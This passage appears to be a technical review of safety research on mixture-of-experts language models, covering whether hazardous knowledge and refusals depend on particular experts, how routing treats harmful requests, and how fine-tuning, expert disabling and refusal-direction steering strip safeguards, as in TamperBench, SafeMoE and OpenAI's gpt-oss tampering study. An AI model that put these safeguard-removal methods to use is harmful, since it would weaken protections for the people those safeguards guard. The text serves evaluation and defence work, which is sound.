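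| Experts switched off | GLM-4.5-Air | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Those identified for the question | 48.0% | 35.5% |
| Those identified for a different question | 7.3% | 7.4% |
| The same number of random experts | 5.0% | 4.4% |

The gap between the first row and the other two is large. In the second row, removing one question's experts hardly affects another question, so these are not simply experts for answering trivia questions. But neither control was matched to the identified experts for routing weight on the question being tested. Switching off experts that a question uses heavily might disrupt the answer even if they hold nothing specific to it. A control that removes random experts with the same routing weight could rule this out.

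Even so, the model usually kept at least part of its knowledge. Only 18% of the questions in GLM and 12% in Qwen became unanswerable in every language. After the removal, the models answered correctly in about 4% of the cases they had previously gotten wrong. Bandarkar and colleagues take this as a sign that a model can reach an answer by other routes. They also say that the experts their method finds are needed to retrieve a fact but may only support a step in the retrieval. Raising the router scores of the same experts did not help the model answer in the other languages.

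The method also covers only part of a model's knowledge. It needs questions that the model answers correctly in only some languages, and it found no experts for about a fifth of these. Removal worked markedly less well when the model had answered correctly in over 80% of the languages. The facts a model has learned best seem the hardest to locate, which is discouraging for anyone worried about well-documented hazards.

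*Deconstructing Pre-training* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared how masking parts of a sparse model, OLMoE, and a dense one, OLMo-7B, affected their performance on simple associations, such as countries and their capitals. Masking the most important 1% of feed-forward neurons cut performance by 35% in OLMoE and 96% in OLMo-7B. Masking the ten most important attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer, cut it by 9% in OLMoE and 50% in OLMo-7B, even though ten heads are 4% of all heads in OLMoE and only 1% in OLMo-7B.

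They conclude that sparsity spreads knowledge more widely. The evidence fits, but the sparse model was trained on twice as many tokens and a different mix of text, with more code and mathematics, which might also explain the difference. The dense model's 96% drop could also mean that it broke down in general, and some of the test items, such as naming the first letter of a word, barely test knowledge. The comparison concerns neurons, so it does not show how many experts a fact depends on.

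### Why the studies disagree

Researchers have drawn quite different conclusions about what experts specialise in.

| Source | Experts per layer | Measured | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral's developers (2024) | 8 | Selection frequency by topic | No obvious pattern |
| *The Illusion of Specialization* | 64 to 128 | Average routing weight by domain | The same experts lead in every domain |
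| Herbst and colleagues | 64 to 128 | Texts with the largest contributions | Narrow linguistic and semantic tasks |
| Lasy and colleagues | 32 to 64 | Features that predict selection | Several unrelated topics per expert |
| Zhuo and colleagues | 128 | Contribution to output features | Broad domains divided into subfields |

Some of the disagreement comes from the size of the experts. One Mixtral expert has about 177 million parameters and one Qwen3-30B-A3B expert has 4.7 million, by the active-parameter formula in the section on counting. With eight large experts per layer, each has to cover an eighth of everything the layer does, so topics can hardly separate. Smaller experts can be more specific, but there are still far fewer of them than topics. Zhuo and colleagues' autoencoder has about 8,000 latents for every expert in the layer. Even in the specially built model in *Geometric Routing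 Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026), which uses the smallest possible experts, only 15% of experts specialized in a single topic.

The evidence on Mixtral is mixed. Hu and colleagues call it more specialised than two models with 60 and 64 experts per layer, contrary to what Mixtral's developers saw. However, they infer this from experts with low values on a score that they define so that high values indicate specialisation. Their three "domains" were an emotion task, a school mathematics test and the whole of MMLU, so the comparison provides little evidence about fields of knowledge.

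Load balancing also limits how far an expert can specialise in a rare subject. If each expert must handle 3.1% of all tokens and a field makes up 0.1% of the text, that field can account for at most 3.2% of any expert's tokens. Lasy and colleagues argue that an expert will tend to take on unrelated subjects, because topics that rarely occur together can share the same parameters without interfering.

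They add that balancing over small batches makes the router split a single subject across many experts, since one batch contains only a few subjects. This is doubtful for OLMoE unless its developers balanced over smaller slices, because its batches hold 4 million tokens, or about a thousand texts of 4,000 tokens each, which must cover many subjects. The general point still has some support, since Bandarkar and colleagues cite 2025 work by Qiu and colleagues in which experts specialised more when balancing covered the whole batch.

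Differences in method probably explain most of the rest. Herbst and colleagues wrote their labels from the 20 texts where an expert contributed most, so the labels leave out its routine work. They tested the labels on ten matching and ten non-matching texts, and most scored above 0.8 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. Always answering "match" would score 0.67 on that test. Lasy and colleagues retested the labelling method with 15 matches among 100 texts and a stricter standard for what counts as a match. The method scored 0.38 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.31 on OLMoE, and always answering "match" would score 0.26. Their own method, which describes several topics per expert, scored 0.49 and 0.60 on the same two models.

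Herbst and colleagues also use a numerical argument against the idea that experts specialize in broad domains. They sorted the vocabulary into groups, varying the number from 10 to 5,000, and measured how far the words each expert promotes deviate from the layer's average. In late layers, the deviation was much larger with 5,000 groups than with 10. But subdividing groups can never lower this kind of measure, so part of the difference comes from the way it is calculated. They did find some experts that look like specialists in a field, including one for patents and law and one for the administrative geography of Iran.

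The results of Zhuo and colleagues and of Lasy and colleagues are closer than their conclusions suggest. Zhuo and colleagues' own list includes an expert for "coding algorithms and musculoskeletal fitness" and another for "Christian theology and role-playing game mechanics". An expert can dominate the Java features in its layer and still be used mostly for other things. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) attributes this to the router, which separates inputs by their position in the model's internal space. There is no reason for that space to be organised by human categories unless developers train for it.

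The most plausible reading is that small experts have real and fairly stable roles, that many have more than one, and that these roles match school subjects only loosely. A realistic target is therefore a set of experts across many layers that the model uses more for biology than for other text, rather than a single "biology expert".

### Hazardous knowledge in ordinary models

Jin and colleagues took three models trained in the ordinary way, chose eight experts per layer by how much more often they were used on hazardous text than on other text, and added copies of those experts. Before any relocation training, the copies received 17% to 27% of the routing weight on biosecurity text and 15% to 22% on cybersecurity text. Eight random experts would get about 3% in the two models with 256 experts per layer and 6% in the one with 128. Some excess is expected because the researchers selected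 these experts for their frequency on such text, but routing on these subjects is clearly uneven. Even so, at least 73% of the weight went to other experts, including the originals of the copies.

It is reasonable to infer that hazardous knowledge is widely spread in such models. Load balancing makes this likely, and the trivia experiments suggest that backup routes exist. *Physics of Language Models* also found that a sparse model with 32 experts per layer used nearly all its parameters to store facts. However, none of this evidence directly concerns weapons-related knowledge.

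No published study appears to have taken an unmodified model, deleted the experts most associated with weapons-related knowledge, and compared the effect on WMDP, a test of that knowledge, with the effect of deleting random experts. Jin and colleagues did run a random control, but on a model into which they had already deliberately moved the knowledge.

Anyone who can run Qwen3.5-35B-A3B could do the missing experiment with little extra compute. They would rank experts by how much more they are used for biosecurity text than for general text, switch off the top eight in each of the 40 layers (320 in all), and run WMDP and MMLU. They would then repeat this with several random sets of the same size, matched for routing weight on the biosecurity text. If switching off the top-ranked experts lowered the WMDP score much more than switching off the matched sets, while the MMLU score held steady,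 this would show that the model depends on those experts to answer WMDP questions. It would not show that the knowledge was gone, because the remaining parameters might recover it after a little further training.

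## Whether refusals and harmful answers depend on a few experts

Papers on the safety of sparse models often run together three claims:

- **Concentrated knowledge:** a few experts hold the hazardous knowledge that a harmful answer would draw on.
- **Concentrated refusal:** a few experts carry the model's refusals, which makes them safety-critical experts.
- **Special routing:** the router sends harmful requests to experts that other requests seldom use.

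Any of these claims can be true without the others, and each needs its own kind of evidence. Suppose the router sends every question about explosives to the same experts, and one of those experts makes the model refuse the dangerous ones. Refusal then depends on a single expert, even though the router sends harmful and harmless questions about explosives to the same place.

| Claim | Supporting observation | Contrary observation |
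|---|---|---|
| Concentrated knowledge | Disabling the experts lowers WMDP scores far more than disabling others that are equally busy, while MMLU holds | WMDP scores fall by similar amounts in both cases |
| Concentrated refusal | Disabling the experts weakens refusals far more than disabling others that are equally busy, while harmless answers stay good | Refusals weaken by similar amounts in both cases |
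| Special routing | Harmful and harmless requests on the same topic, in similar words, go to different experts | Both go to the same experts |

Concentrated knowledge remains untested for weapons-related material in unmodified models, but researchers have done much more work on refusal and routing.

### Evidence that refusal is concentrated

*SAFEx* (Lai, Liao et al., 2025) and *Steering MoE LLMs via Expert (De)Activation* (Fayyaz, Modarressi et al., 2025) found that disabling a small share of a sparse model's experts makes it refuse harmful requests less often.

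The controls are weaker than the claim needs. *SAFEx* compares its chosen experts with random ones only when testing whether a classifier can read harmfulness from an expert's output. It reports no such comparison for disabling them, and all four of its models still refused more than half of the harmful requests afterwards. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RASET*, repeated the intervention on five models and saw average MMLU accuracy fall from 69.9% to 45.4%. The disabled experts were evidently doing general work as well, so some of the lost refusals may be a symptom of a damaged model. (This group was promoting a rival method and may not have got the best out of the original.)

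*RASET* also has a better control. Changing a few selected experts in a DeepSeek model weakened refusals far more than changing the same number of random ones. But the random experts were not matched to the selected ones for how heavily the model uses them on harmful requests. The result supports the conclusion that some experts matter more than others for refusal, but not that they exist for that purpose.

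### Three tests of what the router responds to

Zhang and colleagues also measured routing directly, using two quantities. The first is the overlap between the eight most heavily used experts in each layer for two texts, which runs from 0 to 8. The second is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between two sets of routing weights, $p$ and $q$:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(p,q)=\tfrac12\sum_i p_i\ln\frac{p_i}{m_i}+\tfrac12\sum_i q_i\ln\frac{q_i}{m_i},\qquad m=\tfrac12(p+q)$$

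The Jensen-Shannon divergence between two texts' routing weights is 0 when the weights are identical and, with natural logarithms, 0.69 when the texts share no experts. In a layer with two experts, weights of (0.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7) give about 0.08. The researchers compared the texts token by token and averaged the divergence over tokens and layers.

In their first test, the researchers fed the model a harmful request twice, once followed by a refusal and once by a compliant answer, regardless of which it would have written itself. As a control, they compared refusals of different harmful requests.

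| Model | Overlap: refusal and compliance, same request | Overlap: refusals of different requests | Divergence: refusal and compliance, same request | Divergence: refusals of different requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 7.92 | 5.34 | 0.043 | 0.247 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 7.18 | 6.71 | 0.014 | 0.349 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 7.84 | 5.79 | 0.005 | 0.031 |

Refusals tend to be worded alike, so if the router had a set of experts for refusing, routing should be more similar between two refusals than between a refusal and a compliant answer. Instead, in all three models, routing diverged 6 to 26 times more between two refusals. The overlap figures for Qwen3 add little evidence, because its most used experts barely change even between unrelated domains.

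This test shows that refusing and complying use much the same experts. It cannot show whether harmful requests are routed differently from harmless ones, because the request was the same in both cases and any routing specific to it would cancel out.

The second test used harmless requests, some for program code and some for translation between Cherokee and English. Adding a fixed opening designed to make the model refuse barely changed the routing, with divergences of 0.01 and 0.03 for the two kinds of task and overlaps above 7. Routing differed much more between coding and translation requests that both had this opening, with a divergence of 0.34 and an overlap of 2.9. But code and Cherokee differ far more than most pairs of topics, so the comparison exaggerates how much an ordinary change of topic would affect routing.

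The third test is the most direct test of special routing. Zhang and colleagues rewrote harmful requests as harmless ones with the same topic and sentence structure. For example, a request for a plan to hack into a government database became a request for a plan to protect one. The average divergence was 0.10 for these matched pairs, compared with 0.24 for random pairs of harmful requests and 0.23 for random pairs of harmless ones.

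These figures support the view that routing depends more on topic than on intent. However, a divergence of 0.10 is over 40% of the difference between random requests, so changing the intent did change the routing somewhat. Matched requests also share most of their words. Since routers respond to individual tokens, shared wording would lower the divergence even if routing did not depend on topic. The paper lists only seven pairs, and some change the topic as well as the intent, such as one that replaces deceiving a boss with finding a good job. A useful control would replace one harmless word with another, to show how much routing changes when the wording changes but the intent does not.

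*RARE* (Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from much of the same group, repeats these results and reaches a similar comparative conclusion, that routing is more sensitive to a request's topic than to whether the model refuses it. This does not rule out some sensitivity to harm.

### Routing in Mixtral

*Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts* (Siddiky, 2026) compared how Mixtral routed ten harmless and ten harmful prompts across its 256 experts. Mixtral spread tokens from the two groups almost equally widely, with 176 experts covering 80% of the routing for harmless prompts and 174 for harmful ones. Siddiky classed 216 experts as shared, 22 as favouring harmless prompts and 18 as favouring harmful ones.

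Siddiky also ranked experts by how strongly the model's loss responds to small changes in their router weights. By this measure, the two groups had 245 experts in common, and eight of their top ten were the same. When experts were ranked by how often the router selected them, only three of the top ten were the same.

The number of shared experts depends on a threshold that Siddiky chose after looking at the scores. An expert counts as shared if its share of a layer's routing differs by less than five percentage points between the groups. The average share in Mixtral is 12.5%, so an expert with 12.5% for harmless prompts and 17% for harmful ones would still count as shared, even though its share is over a third higher for harmful prompts. But with only ten prompts per group, some of the 40 remaining experts probably differ by chance. Splitting the harmless prompts into two groups and comparing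 them would show how many.

Siddiky also disabled a few experts in two experiments, and refusals on 100 harmful prompts fell by 10 in one and by 12 in the other. However, the unmodified model refused 24 times in the first experiment and 34 times in the second, so the effect is about as large as the difference between the two baselines. Neither experiment included a comparison with disabling random experts.

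### A classifier that detects harmful requests from routing

The main evidence that routing depends on whether a prompt is harmful comes from Lv, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RouteScan*. They used GPU activity to estimate how many tokens each expert processed while a model read a prompt. For each harmful prompt, they made a harmless version by replacing the dangerous words and keeping the phrasing. The two kinds of prompt overlapped heavily in a plot made without the labels, but a linear classifier still separated them well, with an F1 score of 0.892.

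Lv and colleagues then trained classifiers on some collections of harmful prompts and tested them on others. Across four sparse models on two types of chip, the classifiers scored at least 0.91 on AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen harmless one.

Such a result does not require special experts for harm, because a classifier can add up many tiny differences. If harmful prompts shifted the load on each of OLMoE's 1,024 experts by only a tenth of a standard deviation, and the loads varied independently, the combined shift would be

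$$0.1\times\sqrt{1024}=3.2\ \text{standard deviations}$$

which gives an AUROC of about 0.99. Real loads are correlated, so the true figure would be lower, but no single expert in this example would look unusual.

The classifier may also be detecting vocabulary rather than harm. The paired prompts differ in the words that signal danger, and similar words recur across collections. *RouteScan* also reports high scores on jailbreaks, which are harmful requests disguised to get past a model's refusals. But it compared these with plain harmless prompts, so the classifier could have been detecting the disguise. A harder test would use harmless questions that contain alarming words and harmful requests that avoid them.

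### Where safety experts seem clearest

In *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026) looked for safety experts in gpt-oss-20b, OLMoE and Mixtral. They recorded how often the router ranked each expert first over the last five tokens of 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts. In gpt-oss and OLMoE, most experts showed little difference between the two sets, but a few showed a large one. Mixtral's pattern was more diffuse.

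They summarised this with entropy, which is low when a few experts account for most of the differences. They repeated the measurement with two system prompts, which are instructions that an operator places before the user's request.

| System prompt | gpt-oss, first choice | gpt-oss, all chosen | OLMoE, first choice | OLMoE, all chosen | Mixtral, first choice | Mixtral, all chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
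| None | 1.42 | 2.20 | 1.66 | 2.80 | 3.17 | 3.15 |
| Short instruction to refuse | 1.55 | 1.96 | 2.10 | 2.90 | 3.22 | 3.28 |
| Longer safety instructions | 1.46 | 1.97 | 2.40 | 3.15 | 3.30 | 3.15 |

The "first choice" columns count only the top-ranked expert for each token, and the "all chosen" columns count every expert that runs. On average, counting every expert hardly changes the entropy in Mixtral but raises it by 38% in gpt-oss and 44% in OLMoE, so much of the apparent concentration in those two models comes from ignoring the other experts. In gpt-oss, the top expert has only 1.1 times the weight of the fourth, so a slight change in scores can change which expert ranks first. With all chosen experts counted, gpt-oss is still clearly more concentrated than Mixtral, while OLMoE is close to Mixtral.

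Marbut and colleagues then tested whether these experts matter for refusal. Earlier work had shown that shifting a model's hidden state in a certain direction suppresses refusals. They derived such directions from individual experts' outputs and compared experts picked for their routing differences with random ones. The picked experts did significantly better only in gpt-oss. In OLMoE the two groups did about equally well, and in Mixtral the random experts did better on average under both safety prompts.

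On average, a direction taken from a single expert's output reproduced 78% of the effect of one taken from the whole layer, so one expert's output can contain enough information to affect refusals. This does not show that the model normally relies on that expert, because the researchers had made every expert process every token, including tokens the router would have sent elsewhere, and many experts can pass on a signal that is already in the hidden state they receive.

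Single experts reproduced only 54% of the whole-layer direction's effect at the same layer and token position. Marbut and colleagues attribute the gap to parts of refusal that bypass the experts. Adding a safety system prompt reduced the effect of interventions at this fixed position from about three quarters of the whole-layer effect to under half. The researchers suggest that attention handles refusals that come from instructions in the prompt and the experts handle those learned in training, but they did not test attention separately.

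### An account that fits most of the results

Most of these findings would make sense if the router chooses experts mainly by topic and wording, and those experts, together with attention, determine whether the model refuses. Harmful and harmless requests on the same topic would then share experts, and disabling some of those experts could still weaken refusals.

The tests by Zhang and colleagues fit this well, except for the remaining divergence of 0.10 between matched requests. *RARE* also reports that interventions on Mixtral's hidden state can still suppress refusals when researchers hold its original routing fixed, so refusal in Mixtral cannot depend only on which experts run.

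The findings in *SAFEx* also fit this explanation. It reports that plain harmful requests and benign ones activate experts in similar patterns, and that jailbreaks change the patterns more. A jailbreak rewrites the request, often at length, so a router that follows wording would produce that change without detecting harm. If this explanation is right, refusing requests about malware should also depend on partly different experts from refusing requests about drugs. *SAFEx* pooled many kinds of harm, so its results cannot confirm this.

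Siddiky's results are compatible with the explanation but barely test it. Mixtral's developers also found no obvious routing by topic, so we would expect the model to route harmful and harmless prompts similarly even if the explanation were wrong.

Topic can also make ordinary experts look like safety experts. Suppose an expert handles 30% of tokens in text about computer security and 3% in other text, whatever the writer's intent. If 40% of a harmful prompt set concerns computer security but only 5% of the harmless set does, its usage is

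$$0.40\times30\%+0.60\times3\%=13.8\%$$

on the harmful set and

$$0.05\times30\%+0.95\times3\%\approx4.4\%$$

on the harmless one. The expert appears to be used three times as often for harmful requests, although it does not respond to harm at all. Disabling it might even reduce refusals, because the model would be worse at understanding requests about hacking. Two checks would expose the mistake: comparing harmful and harmless prompts on the same topics, and seeing whether harmless security questions also suffer when the expert is off.

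This could explain some of the differences that Marbut and colleagues found, since they compared general collections of prompts rather than matched pairs. It would also explain why routing differences failed to identify useful experts in Mixtral and OLMoE. OLMoE is also poorly suited to finding safety experts, because without a system prompt it answered 64% of the harmful requests before any intervention.

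The results for gpt-oss are harder to explain this way. In its chat format, the last five tokens of a prompt appear to be formatting markers that are the same for every request, so any difference in routing at those tokens must come from what attention has brought in from the rest of the prompt. That could include the topic, but also the model's assessment of harm. The experts that stood out at those tokens also did better than random ones at suppressing refusals, so harm probably does influence routing in gpt-oss.

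This need not contradict the finding that gpt-oss uses nearly the same experts to refuse and to comply. Some experts may respond to a dangerous request whether the model then refuses or complies. Lasy and colleagues predicted the router's choices in gpt-oss from fine-grained features of the text, with an F1 score of 0.73. Harmfulness could be one of many such features that lead the router to choose an expert, even if that expert mostly handles other things.

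Special routing is therefore unlikely to be a general rule for sparse models, though some may have a weaker form of it. Concentrated refusal has more support, but the evidence supports only the limited claim that some experts contribute more to refusals than others.

### Whether dense models differ

*SAFEx* argues that dependence on particular experts makes sparse models more fragile. Under jailbreaks, the refusal rate of Qwen3-30B-A3B fell from 93.6% to 45.2%, while that of the dense Qwen3-32B fell from 92.6% to 64.8%. But the dense model uses about ten times as many parameters for each token, so its greater capability could explain the gap. A fairer comparison would use a dense model of similar capability with the same safety training.

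Refusals are also easy to suppress in dense models. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found that a single direction in the hidden state largely controls refusal in dense models, and Marbut and colleagues built on that work. The same whole-layer intervention produced harmful answers to over 75% of requests in the dense models and 66% to 94% in the three sparse ones. Sparsity gives an attacker more components to target, but these results do not show that it weakens refusals overall.

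## Testing whether fine-tuning removes a sparse model's safeguards

Someone can remove a model's refusals by fine-tuning without knowing which experts the refusals depend on. In published tests, a few hundred harmful examples were enough to undo the refusals of most sparse models. Dense models fail in the same way, but no study appears to have compared the two under the same conditions.

### Designing the test

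The evaluator first has to choose between testing a hosted fine-tuning service and testing fine-tuning on downloaded weights. In a hosted service, customers upload examples and the provider runs the training, so the provider can reject examples, change the training procedure and test the result before anyone uses it. Someone who downloads the weights faces none of these checks, so a test of an open-weight model should assume that the user has full control. If the developer also sells hosted fine-tuning, that service needs its own test.

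The refusal rate before fine-tuning should be measured on the weights alone, because a company's filter can block requests that the model itself would answer. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) tested K3 through Moonshot's own service with its filter on, and from the official weights at another host with no filter. The second set-up also turned off the model's reasoning, so the filter may not explain every difference in the results.

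Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, offer the most systematic protocol for open-weight models. For each kind of fine-tuning, they fix the number of examples at 1,350 and run 40 trials with different training settings. They discard any trial in which the model loses more than 10% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and keep the most harmful result of the rest. The limit matters because heavy training can damage a model so badly that it agrees to harmful requests but can't help much with them. When they maximised harmfulness alone, Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro score fell from 59% to 18%.

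A full test of a sparse model would go as follows:

1. Measure how often the unmodified model complies with harmful requests, and measure its general ability.
2. Fine-tune it on harmless data, to see what a careless customer might cause.
3. Fine-tune it on data that includes harmful examples, within a fixed budget and with several settings and random seeds.
4. Repeat the measurements at several points during training, and set aside versions that have lost too much ability.
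5. Do the same with a dense model of similar ability, using the same data and the same number of trials.

The number of trials has to be the same for both models, because the best of 40 attempts will usually beat the best of five even if the models are equally fragile.

Qwen3-30B-A3B has 3.3 billion active parameters. By the earlier estimate, its dense equivalent would have three to seven times as many, or 10 to 23 billion. Qwen3-14B, from the same developer and generation, is therefore a better match than Qwen3-32B.

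Many studies test models on only 100 harmful requests. If two models each comply with about half of them, the margin of error on the difference between them is 14 percentage points, so a ten-point gap could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 requests, the margin is about four points. If both models comply with nearly every request after fine-tuning, their final scores can be nearly equal even if one model's safeguards were easier to remove. Comparing how many harmful fine-tuning examples each model needed before it complied with, say, 40% of requests is then more informative.

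### Measuring the routing shift

A sparse model gives the evaluator something extra to record, which is how the routers treat the same requests before and after training. Kim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Defending MoE LLMs against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment*, measure this at the last token of a harmful request. With $p_i$ for the original model's routing weight on expert $i$ and $q_i$ for the fine-tuned model's, the drift in one layer is

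$$d=\sum_i p_i\ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is 0 when the weights are identical. The sum covers every expert in the layer, including those that do not run.

The measure doesn't always track which experts run. In the first section's toy layer, lowering expert 3's score from 1.0 to 0.4 replaced it with expert 2, yet $d$ is only 0.03. Raising expert 1's score from 2.0 to 3.0 gives a $d$ of 0.11, although the same two experts still run. An evaluator should therefore also report how many of the selected experts stayed the same. They should also repeat the measurement on harmless requests to see whether the shift is specific to harmful ones.

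Recording how many training tokens each expert processed also helps, since some process very few. A router's outputs can change even when the router itself isn't trained, because retraining the layers below it alters the hidden state it takes as input.

Kim and colleagues tracked the drift in three small sparse models during two kinds of fine-tuning, one on 5,500 ordinary instructions and answers and the other on 5,000 harmless task examples mixed with 500 harmful ones. In both, the drift on harmful requests and the share of unsafe answers grew as training went on, and both grew much more with the mixed data. The two were strongly correlated, but this is weak evidence that one causes the other, since almost any two quantities that change steadily during training will be correlated.

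### A penalty on routing shift

*SafeMoE*, the remedy Kim and colleagues presented at ICLR in 2026, gives stronger evidence. It adds a penalty for the drift to the training objective, averaged over the model's layers and 100 harmful requests. Before training, the provider stores the original model's routing weights for those requests. The provider then trains the model as usual on the customer's data, and after each pass through the data runs a few extra steps that pull the routing weights back towards the stored ones. The requests come without answers, so the penalty doesn't train the model to imitate refusals.

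Each model answered a standard set of 100 harmful requests, and the table gives the percentage of answers that a separate safety model classed as unsafe. The first three models trained on the mixed data, with summarizing dialogues as the harmless task. The other five trained only on 500 harmful examples.

| Model | Before | After fine-tuning | After fine-tuning with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
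| OLMoE | 0 | 62 | 5 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 3 | 49 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 0 | 70 | 1 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 2 | 84 | 7 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1 | 67 | 4 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 2 | 83 | 2 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 7 | 79 | 3 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 7 | 78 | 8 |

With 100 requests, a score of 5 is consistent with a true rate from about 2% to 11%, so the small differences in the last column mean little. The drop from the middle column to the last is far too large to be chance. The models also kept what the harmless examples taught them, losing at most about one point on the summarising task.

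Some of the models lost accuracy along with their safeguards. On a cleaned-up version of MMLU, Mixtral's accuracy fell from 78.9% to 66.5%, a relative loss of 16%. The attack on Mixtral would not count as successful under the 10% limit that Hossain and colleagues apply to MMLU-Pro. The other four large models lost less than 10%, and Qwen3-30B-A3B lost almost nothing.

The penalty added 17 seconds, or 2.1%, to an 809-second training run on OLMoE, and 2.3% when Kim and colleagues trained all of the model's parameters. Mixing safe examples into the training data added about as much time but left OLMoE at 46% and DeepSeek-V2-Lite at 25%. Penalising only the upper half of OLMoE's layers, where routing shifted most, worked about as well as penalising all of them.

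Kim and colleagues conclude that refusals depend on sending harmful requests to safety-critical experts, but their results could also arise because the penalty preserves part of the hidden state. A router calculates its scores directly from the hidden state, so if the router itself hardly changes, holding its output steady also holds part of the hidden state steady. An OLMoE layer has 64 experts, and routing weights depend only on differences between scores, so the penalty constrains 63 independent combinations of the hidden state's entries. Refusal in dense models also depends on the hidden state, as the previous section described, so a penalty on the hidden state might protect a dense model just as well.

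To tell these explanations apart, an evaluator could run the fine-tuned model while forcing each layer to use the experts that the original model would have chosen. If refusals came back, the routing shift would have caused their loss; otherwise, the damage would lie in the experts, in attention or in the hidden state. *RARE* reports that researchers can suppress Mixtral's refusals with its routing held fixed, which suggests that refusals do not depend on routing alone.

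### Who can apply such a penalty

The penalty has no effect unless the person running the training includes it. The provider of a hosted service can add it to every customer's run, whatever the customer uploads. A developer that has released its weights cannot enforce it, because people who want to remove the refusals will train without it. Hossain and colleagues make the same point about all defences that act during or after fine-tuning.

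A provider can also stop training early. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) taught open models to write insecure code and then checked whether they gave malicious answers to unrelated prompts, an effect called emergent misalignment. In DeepSeek-V3.1, a sparse model with 671 billion parameters, the effect was not significant at step 8 of 40, when the model had already learned at least 93% of the coding task. Testing at intervals would therefore let a provider keep a version from before the damage that has learned most of what the customer wants, but someone who has the weights can continue training past that point.

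The developer of an open-weight model has to build in any protection before release, which the next section covers.

### The wider tests cover dense models

*TamperBench* covers 21 models and nine kinds of tampering. Eight involve fine-tuning, and the ninth changes the model's internal vectors while it runs. All 21 models are dense and have at most 8 billion parameters. They come from the Llama, Qwen3 and Mistral families and include five versions of Llama with added defences. The benchmark therefore provides dense-model results for comparison, but no results for sparse models.

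Hossain and colleagues score each answer from 0 to 1 for compliance, detail and plausibility. For every model, at least one kind of tampering raised the average score above 0.74 without exceeding the limit on lost ability. The undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90. Harmless fine-tuning had a smaller effect, with Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaging 0.35, compared with 0.85 after deliberate tampering.

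Larger dense models were no more resistant to harmful fine-tuning. In a smaller follow-up experiment, Qwen3-32B scored 0.86 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93 after harmful adapter training, both higher than their 8-billion-parameter relatives. Very small models scored lower, but mainly because their harmful answers were vaguer. A weaker model can therefore look safer on this scale without refusing more often, which is another reason to compare sparse and dense models of similar ability.

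These scores can't be compared with the percentages for sparse models above because the two studies used different requests and judges, and searched for the best attack to different extents. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) report in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* that safeguards built to resist fine-tuning can fail against simpler changes, so passing a fine-tuning test would not be enough to call any model secure.

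### OpenAI's worst-case test of a sparse model

The most ambitious published test concerns gpt-oss-120b, a sparse model. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) investigated what a capable adversary could do with the model after release. They assumed the adversary had technical expertise, good training data and a computing budget of perhaps a million dollars or more, but not enough to build such a model from scratch. At $3 per chip-hour, a million dollars buys about 330,000 chip-hours, roughly a sixth of the 2.1 million reported for the original training.

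The researchers separated two goals that most tests combine. To remove refusals, they used reinforcement learning that rewarded compliance. Refusals of unsafe requests fell to nearly 0%, while scores on a general science test stayed about the same. To add dangerous skills, they trained further versions on biology and on hacking exercises.

The model improved substantially in biology. On one test about biological threats, the released model scored 0 because it always refused, while the tampered model exceeded the expert baseline of about 20%. The tampered model still fell short of experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. OpenAI's o3, a closed model that the company had judged to be below its "High" risk level, did better than the tampered model on all but one of the company's biology tests. The training data included the biology and chemistry questions from WMDP, so evaluators could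 no longer use them to test that version.

Training on 264 hacking challenges barely improved the model's performance. The original model had never refused the cyber tests, so there were no refusals to remove. Most of its failures came from poor planning and clumsy tool use. It solved nothing in simulated networks without hints.

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisory group concluded that even with this training the model did not reach "High" capability in either field. Wallace and colleagues warn that they may have underestimated the worst case because their datasets were small and their tools basic. They also compared their tampered model with unmodified rival open models, which would exaggerate how much risk gpt-oss added.

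The study shows how easily fine-tuning removes refusals, but not whether sparsity matters, because it includes no comparable dense model. Its reassuring result on capability is also dated. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, quotes an estimate by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) that recent open models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months in cyber skills. On its narrower tests, AISI placed DeepSeek-V4-Pro between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, both of which came out after o3. Even without fine-tuning, the open models of 2026 may therefore exceed the level OpenAI used as its reference point.

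### How rarely developers publish such tests

In an August 2026 review, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues checked the documentation of ten widely downloaded language model families released in 2025. Only OpenAI reported testing a deliberately fine-tuned version of its model, gpt-oss. The reviewers found no mention of such tests in the documents for DeepSeek-R1 and GLM-4.5, two other large sparse models. They note that a developer may have run tests without reporting them. Their sample stops in October 2025, so it leaves out the largest models of 2026.

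No public evaluation appears to cover a fine-tuned version of an open model with more than a trillion parameters. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by the British institute and its American counterpart, came out before Moonshot released the weights. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits and offensive operations during the evaluation. Fine-tuning would therefore have had few refusals to remove for that kind of request.

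### What fine-tuning a sparse model costs

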